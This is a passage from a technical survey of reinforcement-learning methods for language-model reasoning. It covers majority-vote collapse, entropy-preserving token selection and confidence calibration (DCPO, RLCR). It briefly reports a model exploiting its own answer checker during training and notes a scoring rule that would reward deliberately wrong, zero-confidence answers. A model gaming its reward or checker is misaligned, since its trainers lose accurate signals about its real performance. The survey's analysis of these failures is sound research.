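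For simplicity, the example assumes that the vote always picks the more likely answer. With eight samples, the wrong answer would win the first vote only 48 per cent of the time and tie 26 per cent of the time, so the right answer could take the lead by luck and be reinforced instead. The example also simplifies by updating the reference every round. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 0.77. He and colleagues tried a penalty weight of 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ and so hardly limits them.

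They tested the theory by training on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. For each problem, the most common answer at the first step made up only 7 to 15 per cent of responses. After 50 steps, the same answer made up 98.5 to 99.8 per cent. Training can therefore turn a very weak initial preference into near-unanimity without any information about which answer is right.

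*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO makes weak majorities particularly influential because it gives more weight to each response with the rarer outcome. The paper proposes giving no positive reward when the vote is weak or close. This avoids many doubtful labels, but a wrong answer with a large majority is still rewarded.

### Rise and fall in longer training

He and colleagues compared majority voting with an answer key as the source of reward, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 questions with eight responses per question. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first the majority reward worked at least as well as the answer key. Later the average majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell on both the training questions and the tests. Token entropy also fell faster than in the run with the answer key.

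They then tested four other rewards based on the model's own confidence:

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy (as in RENT) | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability | Repetitive text |
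| Probability | High probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

Repetition lowers average entropy because repeated text is easy to predict. Short answers score well on total probability because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below one.

Tuning the training settings mostly changed when the decline began. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it did not collapse during the full pass through the data. More votes make the label less noisy, but they also push the model more consistently towards the same answer, whether or not it is right. Even the most stable settings failed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

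He et al. call collapse inevitable for rewards of this kind, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did not collapse in a run of about 260 steps. It might have collapsed later, but they did not show that it would.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run with the same Qwen3 base model in which, by the last 50 steps, the model answered "1" to almost every question. Accuracy had dropped from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, roughly the share of questions to which 1 is the right answer. The samples agreed almost completely on every question, so agreement could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

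Token entropy can be high in a collapsed model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every question. A developer who monitored only token entropy could mistake this for healthy variety. Comparing answers across unrelated questions would reveal this extreme case, but not an earlier stage in which the model repeats one wrong answer for each question and those answers differ between questions.

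### Small training sets

Training stayed stable when the set of questions was small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO's questions, with 32 questions per step. The runs with 32 or 128 questions did not collapse, but all those with 512 or more did. Three repetitions with 32 and 512 questions gave the same results. After 600 steps, the model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the training questions, was about twice as large with 512 questions as with 32. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes how the model answers those questions without changing how it answers in general.

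Test-time training often uses small sets of problems. In one experiment, training a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised its accuracy on those problems, and the gain lasted. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

However, agreement can stop being a useful warning even when accuracy is stable. In the run with 32 questions, the majority reward approached 1, meaning the samples agreed on nearly all the training questions. He and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of 64 votes. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong and agreement was still increasing, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved slightly. On those 32 questions, agreement would have been completely misleading as a sign of correctness.

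### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to predict how much a base model will gain from training with an answer key. They reason that a model takes longer to collapse under majority voting if its most common answers are right more often. They define reward accuracy as the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward matches the reward an answer key would give. This can be above zero even when the majority is wrong. If ten responses split 4-3-2-1 and only the single vote is right, the groups of three and two correctly receive no reward, so reward accuracy is 50 per cent.

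The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. In practice, nearly all the samples must by then agree on a wrong answer to nearly every question. The table compares this step with the gain in AIME 2024 accuracy from one pass of training with the answer key, and with the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

| Base model | Model Collapse Step | Gain with answer key (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
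|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The Model Collapse Step has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the gain, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k difference. This is promising but not conclusive, because the comparison covers only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family.

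To reduce the compute the test needs, He and colleagues updated the weights after every question in the batch, which makes the models collapse sooner. They estimate that this version takes 1.19 billion tokens to test all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with the answer key. The models collapsed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. If these steps are listed in the table's order, the rank correlation drops to 0.86, about the same as for the pass@k difference. The faster test still separates the three weakest models from the others, but it ranks OLMo-2-7B above Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained far more.

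The order can also change with other training settings. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more stable than Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reverse of the table. Their formula for reward accuracy also compares each response with the known answer, although they describe the measure as needing no answer key. Without a key, a developer would have to detect collapse another way, such as watching for agreement to approach 1. He and colleagues did not test whether that predicts gains equally well.

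### Adding information from outside the vote

Several proposed remedies make the reward depend on something other than the current model's vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so a wrong answer does not always become the label just because it is the most common. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes supervision from a different view of the data, such as reworded questions, or from a source separate from the current policy, and reports more stable training.

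He and colleagues had the model check its own work in Countdown, where checking whether an expression reaches the target is much easier than finding one that does. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checker, but it recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, and the true success rate kept rising.

### Agreement as a target and as a side effect

These failures do not show that training with an answer key has the same effect on agreement. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. Under a majority reward, each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. An answer key reverses the signs. Training with the key can still make the model more consistent, but on this question it pushes the model towards the right answer.

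The two rewards also differ when every response is wrong. If eight wrong responses split 4-2-1-1, the majority reward gives +1 to each of the four with the most common answer and −1 to each of the others, so it directly strengthens the most common mistake. A correctness reward gives no gradient in this case.

Majority-vote training pushes agreement towards 1 whether the leading answer is right or wrong, which directly removes its value as a signal of correctness on the training questions. Any such loss from training with an answer key is indirect, and Yu and colleagues found almost none on average in tests on factual questions.

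## Token-selective training methods compared

Training with verifiable rewards tends to narrow the range of a model's responses. Since mid-2025, several groups have tried to prevent this by treating some tokens differently in each update. Most of these methods raised accuracy in their developers' own tests, and one held token entropy steady for 5,000 steps. The developers aimed to keep the model exploring, and their main experiments did not test whether preserving randomness also makes confidence scores more reliable.

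### Training only on high-entropy tokens

A model is nearly certain of most of the tokens it writes. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at half the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth. The most uncertain tokens, which they call forking tokens, were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" that start or redirect a line of reasoning. The most certain were word endings and pieces of formulas.

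Their rule trains only on the forks. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is a token's usual clipped term in the objective, the trainer maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\bigl[H_{i,t} \ge \tau\bigr]\,\ell_{i,t}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ selects the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in the batch. The rest of the method, including Clip-Higher, follows DAPO.

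| Base model | Average of six mathematics sets, all tokens → top 20% (%) | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 → 54.2 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 → 64.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 → 70.7 | 45.6 → 56.7 |

The gain from training on only the top 20 per cent of tokens grew with model size. Training on the other 80 per cent gave much worse results. Using the top 20 per cent also kept overall entropy higher than using 10, 50 or 100 per cent, at least until accuracy levelled off.

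Higher entropy at forking tokens does not necessarily make the answers more varied. After 1,360 steps of ordinary DAPO training on Qwen3-14B, 87 per cent of the most uncertain positions were the same as in the base model, and the positions that started with the most entropy tended to gain the most. But Wu and colleagues found that in DAPO-32B, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell by more than half.

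A side experiment by Wang and colleagues may be more useful to someone who samples repeatedly. They varied Qwen3-8B's sampling temperature separately at the forks and at all other tokens. Raising it moderately at the forks improved AIME scores, whereas raising it at other tokens could produce nonsense. Raising the temperature only at the forks might therefore make samples more varied without the usual loss of accuracy. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers would disagree with each other more often.

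### An entropy term in the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, keep every token but give the uncertain ones a larger advantage. In their code, the new advantage is

$$A'_t = A_t + \min\Bigl(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Bigr)$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ for GRPO and $\kappa = 2$. (Their written formula also divides the first term by $\kappa$.) At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. The cap ensures that the extra term never changes the sign.

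The trainer treats $H_t$ as a fixed number, so the objective doesn't reward higher entropy as an entropy bonus would. In a correct response, the larger advantage makes the sampled token more likely, so the model becomes more certain at the positions where it had been uncertain. Cheng and colleagues describe this as intended, because the extra term shrinks as the model gains confidence, which keeps it from dominating training.

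When the cap has no effect, the extra term depends only on the context, not the sampled token. Such a term leaves the gradient unchanged when averaged over all the tokens the model could have sampled, just as entropy polarity averages to zero. The method's effect must then come mainly from the cap, the randomness of individual samples and repeated updates on the same batch, which may be why its results are so uneven.

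Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report better accuracy and pass@k than their baselines, for $k$ up to 256. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports a rerun of their method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 45.1 per cent on six mathematics sets, compared with 44.2 for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method scored 41.0 and GRPO 42.9. Once entropy started to fall, it fell faster with the method than with plain GRPO. Jin and colleagues' run with an entropy term in the advantage also ended with almost no entropy.

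### STEER: limiting the largest changes

The same paper proposes STEER, which estimates how much each token's update will change the entropy and weakens the updates with the largest effects. The estimate uses the token's probability, its advantage, the entropy at that position and whether clipping applies. If $\Omega$ is the estimated change, the token's weight in the update is

$$\lambda = \exp\Bigl(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max |\Omega|}\Bigr)$$

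where the maximum is over the batch. With the published setting, the token with the largest estimated change gets a weight of 0.7, and one with half that change gets 0.84.

STEER weakens large increases in entropy as well as large decreases, but it can still stop a collapse if the decreases are concentrated in fewer, larger changes. Suppose one token would lower entropy by 10 units and nine others would each raise it by 1, for a net change of −1. Weights of 0.7 for the first token and 0.965 for each of the others would make the net change about +1.7.

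On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6 per cent, compared with 44.2 for GRPO. Each figure is the mean of two training runs. The other methods scored closer to GRPO in the same tests: 45.7 for Clip-Cov, 44.8 for training on forking tokens, 44.7 for Clip-Higher and 44.4 for KL-Cov. On Qwen2.5-14B, STEER raised the average from 42.9 to 45.2.

In a harder test with nearly all clipping removed, entropy collapsed under both GRPO and Cheng and colleagues' method, while it rose rapidly with an entropy bonus. Under STEER, entropy declined at first and then held steady, and average accuracy was 48.5 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent under GRPO.

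### Semantic entropy before training, token entropy during it

Of these methods, only SENT uses the spread of final answers. Before training, Cao, Bai and colleagues (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) sample eight responses to every question, group them by final answer and compute the semantic entropy. They then train in two stages, first on the questions with low semantic entropy and then on those with high.

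During training, a penalty for moving away from a reference model restrains the tokens with low entropy. Its weight is

$$\beta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for the 20\% of tokens with the highest entropy} \\ 2 & \text{for the few low-entropy tokens with the highest covariance} \\ 0.5 & \text{for all other low-entropy tokens} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues remove the low-entropy tokens from the update, while SENT lets training use them but limits how far they can move.

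Cao and colleagues tested three base models. The averages below cover six mathematics sets, with 16 responses per question:

| Base model | GRPO (%) | SENT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.5 | 66.5 |

The gain on the 1.5B model is due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline, which scored below the untrained model's average of 37.9 per cent. GRPO probably made the model worse because training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, whereas the same model's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens in Wu and colleagues' tests. The 14B average may also be unreliable, because SENT's scores on MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and AMC 2023 are identical, which may be a copying error.

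The semantic ordering contributed little once the token penalty was in place. On the 1.5B model, the penalty alone averaged 43.3 per cent, the ordering alone 42.1 and both together 43.8. In the full method, entropy fell quickly in the first stage and rose again in the second. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO, exploded with an entropy bonus and declined steadily when Cao and colleagues trained only on high-entropy tokens. Wang and colleagues had combined this last rule with Clip-Higher, so the rule alone may not prevent a decline. It also barely improved on GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 38.8 per cent against 38.7.

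Cao and colleagues treat questions with low semantic entropy as easy. But a question also has zero semantic entropy if the model always gives the same wrong answer, so SENT places it among the easiest. Recomputing semantic entropy after training would have shown whether the number of such questions had grown, but the main experiments use semantic entropy only to order the data.

### STARE and SCOPE

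Two methods from 2026 narrow the intervention further. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by surprisal, $-\ln \pi(o_t)$, which measures how unlikely each token was when the model sampled it. This differs from selecting uncertain positions, because the sampled token can be the most likely one even where many others are plausible. While average token entropy is below 0.3 nats, STARE takes the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest surprisal in responses with a positive advantage and multiplies their advantage by 1.1. Above this entropy target, which STEER does not have, training reverts to ordinary GRPO.

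Rewarding an unlikely token usually raises entropy, so the extra 10 per cent counteracts the collapse. With the entropy target switched off, a multiplier of as little as 1.01 slowed the decline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2.0 made training diverge. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' estimate that updates lowering entropy and updates raising it differ by only about 0.2 per cent in total.

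Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps. With their own version of GRPO, entropy approached zero by about step 1,000 and accuracy on AIME stopped improving. STARE kept entropy near 0.3, and accuracy continued to rise. STARE averaged 54.4 per cent across six test sets, compared with 49.1 for their GRPO, and its gain over GRPO was 5.9 points on a 14B model and 4.6 on a 32B model. Luo and colleagues took many of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the comparison with their own GRPO is more reliable.

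The tokens that STARE boosted in a 32B model included "but", "instead" and "verification", which resemble the forking tokens. Models trained with STARE also solved more AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts than models trained with GRPO. That suggests some useful variety among the answers, but it doesn't show how often the samples agreed on problems the models got wrong.

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) proposes SCOPE, which uses a penalty like SENT's but applies it to only about 5 per cent of tokens. Jang and colleagues attribute the collapse to premature overconfidence at a few decision points, and choose the tokens by a redistribution score calculated for each one. The method also applies to training that uses the model's own signals as the reward. They report consistent improvements in mathematics in both settings, and say that controlling these few tokens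 is enough to sustain diverse reasoning.

### Six methods under the same conditions

The developers' tests differ in models, data and baselines, so their gains cannot be ranked against each other. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six methods under one set of conditions. (They are not the group that measured semantic entropy on factual questions.) The six include GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, but none of the methods described so far in this section. The other two are EP-GRPO, which adjusts the advantage according to the model's entropy, and GTPO, which limits the growth in entropy that comes from penalising confident responses. (This GTPO comes from Simoni and colleagues. Tan and Pan gave the same name to a different method, which adds entropy to the advantage.)

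They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 8,000 problems, with eight responses per problem. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each table cell gives the 3B result, then the 7B result.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | Average of five sets (%) | Pass@64 on MATH500 (%) | Solution strategies retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
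| Untrained | 48.6 / 36.0 | 23.1 / 19.5 | 92.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 / 71.8 | 24.4 / 31.7 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 / 77.2 | 24.4 / 33.4 | 91.2 / 92.6 | 91.1 / 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov (7B before failure) | 65.4 / 72.8 | 27.8 / 28.6 | 93.2 / – | 96.0 / 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 / 68.6 | 23.4 / 35.7 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 / 73.2 | 22.8 / 31.0 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 96.2 |
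| GTPO | 61.0 / 71.0 | 24.0 / 31.4 | 85.6 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 85.9 |

The accuracy ranking of the methods changed with model size and measure. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B and KL-Cov at 7B, while DAPO scored highest on MATH500 at 7B. Entropy did not predict the ranking. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but was less accurate.

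Much of this reshuffling could be noise. Yu and colleagues trained each model once and scored one greedy answer per problem. On either AIME set, one extra right answer adds 3.3 points. Even on MATH500, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the six trained 3B models all score within 4.4 points of each other. The results therefore show that entropy predicts accuracy poorly here, but they don't show that the methods are equally good.

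GTPO is the clearest case of near-zero entropy accompanying a loss of variety that accuracy did not reveal. It drove token entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet scored 61.0 and 71.0 per cent on MATH500, within 3 points of GRPO at both sizes. However, it had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest solution strategies at both sizes.

GTPO's answers still varied between samples. On the 3B model, the greedy answer was right on 61.0 per cent of problems, while at least one of 64 samples was right on 85.6 per cent. So on roughly a quarter of the problems, at least one sample must have disagreed with a wrong greedy answer. It is unknown whether that disagreement was frequent enough to show up among ten samples.

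Clip-Cov failed on the 7B model, where MATH500 accuracy dropped from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. (These figures come from the paper's text, but its results table gives 72.8 per cent for step 3,600, and the five-set average of 28.6 depends on that higher figure.) Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Almost every response then earned no reward, so most groups had no reward differences for GRPO to learn from. Clip-Cov's rule also rarely applied, because it depends on the advantages GRPO computes from those differences.

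### Entropy in right and wrong responses

An average cannot show where the entropy is. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate token entropy separately for right and wrong responses. If $p_+$ is the probability of a right response and $p_- = 1 - p_+$, then

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p_+ H_+ + p_- H_-$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the average token entropies of right and wrong responses. In the example below, two different outcomes of training give the same average.

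| | Share right | $H_+$ | $H_-$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After, more right answers | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| After, more certain when wrong | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The average falls from 0.30 to 0.24 in both the second and third rows, so a developer who tracks only the average could not distinguish them. In the second row, the model is more accurate and its wrong responses show as much uncertainty as before. In the third, the model is no more accurate, and much of the uncertainty that could have warned a user is gone.

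Wrong responses had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 models for which Yu and colleagues report the comparison. To control for question difficulty, they also compared right and wrong responses to the same question, using the 40 to 57 questions per model that had at least eight of each. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded equality in all but the two GTPO models, where entropy had fallen furthest.

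This is the most direct evidence in the comparison that some uncertainty signal survives training, and also a hint that extreme collapse can weaken the signal. But it leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, because they have too few right responses. It also doesn't measure how well token entropy would rank answers to different questions, which a confidence score has to do.

### Entropy within and between solution strategies

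The split can go further. Among right responses with valid reasoning, Yu and colleagues separate variety between solution strategies from variety within each strategy. If $Z$ is the strategy of a response $o$, then

$$H(o \mid \text{right, valid}) = H(Z) + H(o \mid Z)$$

where both terms on the right cover the same responses. A language model sorted the responses by strategy, and people checked a sample of its decisions. Losing entropy from the second term makes the wording more uniform, while losing it from the first means that the model has given up ways of solving the problem.

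The effective number of strategies is $e^{H(Z)}$. If a model divides its correct responses 50-30-20 among three strategies before training and 80-15-5 afterwards, the effective number falls from 2.8 to 1.8. The model retains 66 per cent of its original variety, although all three strategies still occur. In the experiments, retention was between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent, so every method lost some variety but most lost little. Methods that retained more tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory.

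Agreement between samples depends on the entropy among the wrong answers to a question ($H_{\text{wrong}}$), which was not measured. $H_{\text{wrong}}$ can fall to zero while $H_-$ stays high, because the wording still varies.

### Two tests of the covariance formula

Yu and colleagues also test the covariance formula that Cui and colleagues use to explain why entropy falls. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual changes. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports a correlation of at most 0.05, and Jin and colleagues also found only a weak one.

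The difference comes from the formula's inputs. Yu and colleagues used the actual logit changes between checkpoints, so their result confirms the calculus linking logits to entropy. In the other tests, the entropy change was predicted from the advantages, which also requires the simplified account of how rewards change the logits. STEER's own estimate did better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.42, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

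Yu and colleagues also found that, after GRPO on the 3B model, the top 1 per cent of tokens by covariance accounted for 83 per cent of the positive covariance in wrong responses but only 10 per cent in right ones. Methods that act on the highest values, such as Clip-Cov, are therefore likely to intervene mainly in wrong responses. Preserving variety there would help an uncertainty signal if it led to different final answers, but nobody has checked whether it does.

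### Measurements of confidence

The next table lists what each group measured and whether this included calibration, agreement or answer entropy after training.

| Method | Main measurements | Calibration, agreement or answer entropy after training |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy tokens only (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy, response length, token entropy | None in the main results |
| Entropy in the advantage (Cheng and colleagues) | Accuracy, pass@k | None among the stated metrics |
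| STEER (*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*) | Accuracy, pass@k, token entropy | None in the main results |
| SENT (Cao and colleagues) | Accuracy, pass@k, response length, token entropy | None in the main results; answer entropy before training only |
| STARE (Luo and colleagues) | Accuracy, pass@32, response length, token entropy | None in the main results |
| SCOPE (Jang and colleagues) | Performance in mathematics | None mentioned in the abstract |
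| GTPO and five others (Yu and colleagues) | Accuracy, pass@64, token entropy by outcome, strategies retained | None |

These methods have therefore not been tested as a way to repair uncertainty estimation. A first test could use the 32 responses per AIME problem that Luo and colleagues sampled from models trained with and without STARE.

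## Confidence trained directly: DCPO and its alternatives

Token-selective methods aim to keep a model's responses varied, so any benefit to its confidence scores would be a side effect. A more direct approach also uses the answer key to teach the model how likely its answers are to be right. Ma and colleagues took this approach in Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), presented at ICML 2026. In their tests, DCPO improved calibration without losing accuracy, but another group later reran it and found no advantage over plain GRPO in calibration error on mathematics.

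### Rising confidence under GRPO

Ma and colleagues first measured the effect of plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues report these two error figures as results for AIME 2024, but the figures match the averages over five benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

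They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but they cannot have plotted that. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, would have a confidence of 0.00004. The plotted values near 0.9 only make sense as an average per token, so the rise, like the one Jin and colleagues found, is mostly the fall in token entropy measured another way.

The calibration errors don't fit the average confidence either. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5 per cent would mean an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported figure is 0.370. The average confidence may have been measured on other questions, or the confidence score may have been computed differently.

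Whether calibration got worse also depends on the measure. During the same training, the ECE of token probability fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 per cent. The ECE of the confidence the model stated in words also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372. The clearer evidence of harm is that confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The AUROC of stated confidence dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, and the AUROC of token probability fell on four of the five benchmarks.

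### One correct response or many

A policy can maximise a correctness reward without putting all its probability on a single correct response, contrary to what Ma and colleagues claim. If a question has two correct responses, always giving the first, always giving the second, and any mixture of the two all earn the full reward. Their proof relies on the fact that a linear objective has an optimum at a corner of the set of distributions, where one response has probability 1, but that doesn't mean every optimum is at a corner. In the detailed proof in the paper's appendix, they concede that any distribution over correct responses does equally well.

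Concentration therefore needs another cause, and the update rule can be one. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.4. Both correct responses have the same advantage, so the natural policy gradient raises their logits equally and the first stays twice as likely as the second. When the wrong response has fallen to 0.01, the correct responses are at 0.66 and 0.33. The ordinary policy gradient changes the logits of rarer responses more slowly, so if it takes many small steps, the correct responses are at about 0.88 and 0.11 when the wrong one reaches 0.01. The reward is the same in both cases. Chance can add to the effect, because a correct response that the model doesn't sample gets no direct reinforcement.

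A model that puts all its probability on one correct response is not overconfident on that question, because it is always right. Ma and colleagues extend the argument to wrong answers. They note that a network's probabilities change smoothly with the input, whereas correctness does not, so a model that is certain on one question will also be certain on very similar questions with different answers. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that a correctness reward favours always giving the most likely answer, however unsure the model is.

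### A reward for stated confidence

One remedy is to reward the model for reporting its chances honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After each answer, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

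$$R = Z - (c - Z)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, the wrong answer would have got −0.01. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

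Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with even odds of being correct has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary correctness training on Qwen2.5-7B:

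| Training and confidence score | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier, a second 7B model trained to judge the first model's answers, did about as well on tasks in the training domain, so correctness training had not erased the evidence needed to spot errors. RLCR did better on tasks outside that domain, with an AUROC of 0.68 for the models trained on HotpotQA, compared with 0.58 for the classifier.

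Stated confidence can also improve repeated sampling, as weighting each sampled answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, with the total exceeding 1.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration interfere when both depend on the same update. Take one question that the model answers correctly with probability $\mu$, and let $\varphi$ be the confidence attached to each response, with average $\bar{\varphi}$. Training for accuracy shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones. If right responses have higher confidence, this raises $\bar{\varphi}$. But if the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires $\bar{\varphi}$ to fall. The inner product of the two gradients, measured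 in the way natural policy gradient measures distance, is

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar{\varphi}}\,\text{Cov}(Z, \varphi)$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss. With overconfidence and a positive covariance, this is negative, so a step that improves one objective worsens the other.

The assumption of positive covariance is mild, since within a question it only means that right responses have higher confidence on average. A less visible assumption matters more. The loss compares average confidence with accuracy, so raising accuracy also narrows the gap, but the proof leaves out this effect by treating accuracy as a fixed target. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.4, and confidence averages 0.98 in right responses and 0.94 in wrong ones. Raising $\mu$ to 0.5 lifts average confidence by only 0.004, so the gap shrinks by 0.096. For a squared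 loss, the full inner product is

$$2(\bar{\varphi} - \mu)\,\mu(1-\mu)\,(1 - D)$$

where $D$ is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. $D$ cannot exceed 1, so in an overconfident model this is never negative. The conflict therefore comes from holding the target fixed, which is a common choice in training, and not from any basic opposition between accuracy and calibration.

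Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, found no conflict because they used a different objective. Their method, which Ma and colleagues call CCGSPG, takes the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities as its confidence and compares it with that response's own outcome instead of the average. When rewards are 0 or 1, the accuracy and calibration terms then both raise the probability of a right response and lower that of a wrong one.

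Gains could be small even when the directions agreed. On six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO had an ECE of 0.501 and an accuracy of 42.8 per cent. The lightest calibration setting gave 0.491 and 44.6 per cent, and the strongest gave 0.464 and 43.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues (not the ProRL team) suggest that the strongest setting lowers accuracy by making the update steps too large. The gains were much larger on logic puzzles, where ECE was 0.126 instead of 0.497 and accuracy was 79 per cent instead of 38.

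### Separate rewards and the group's accuracy

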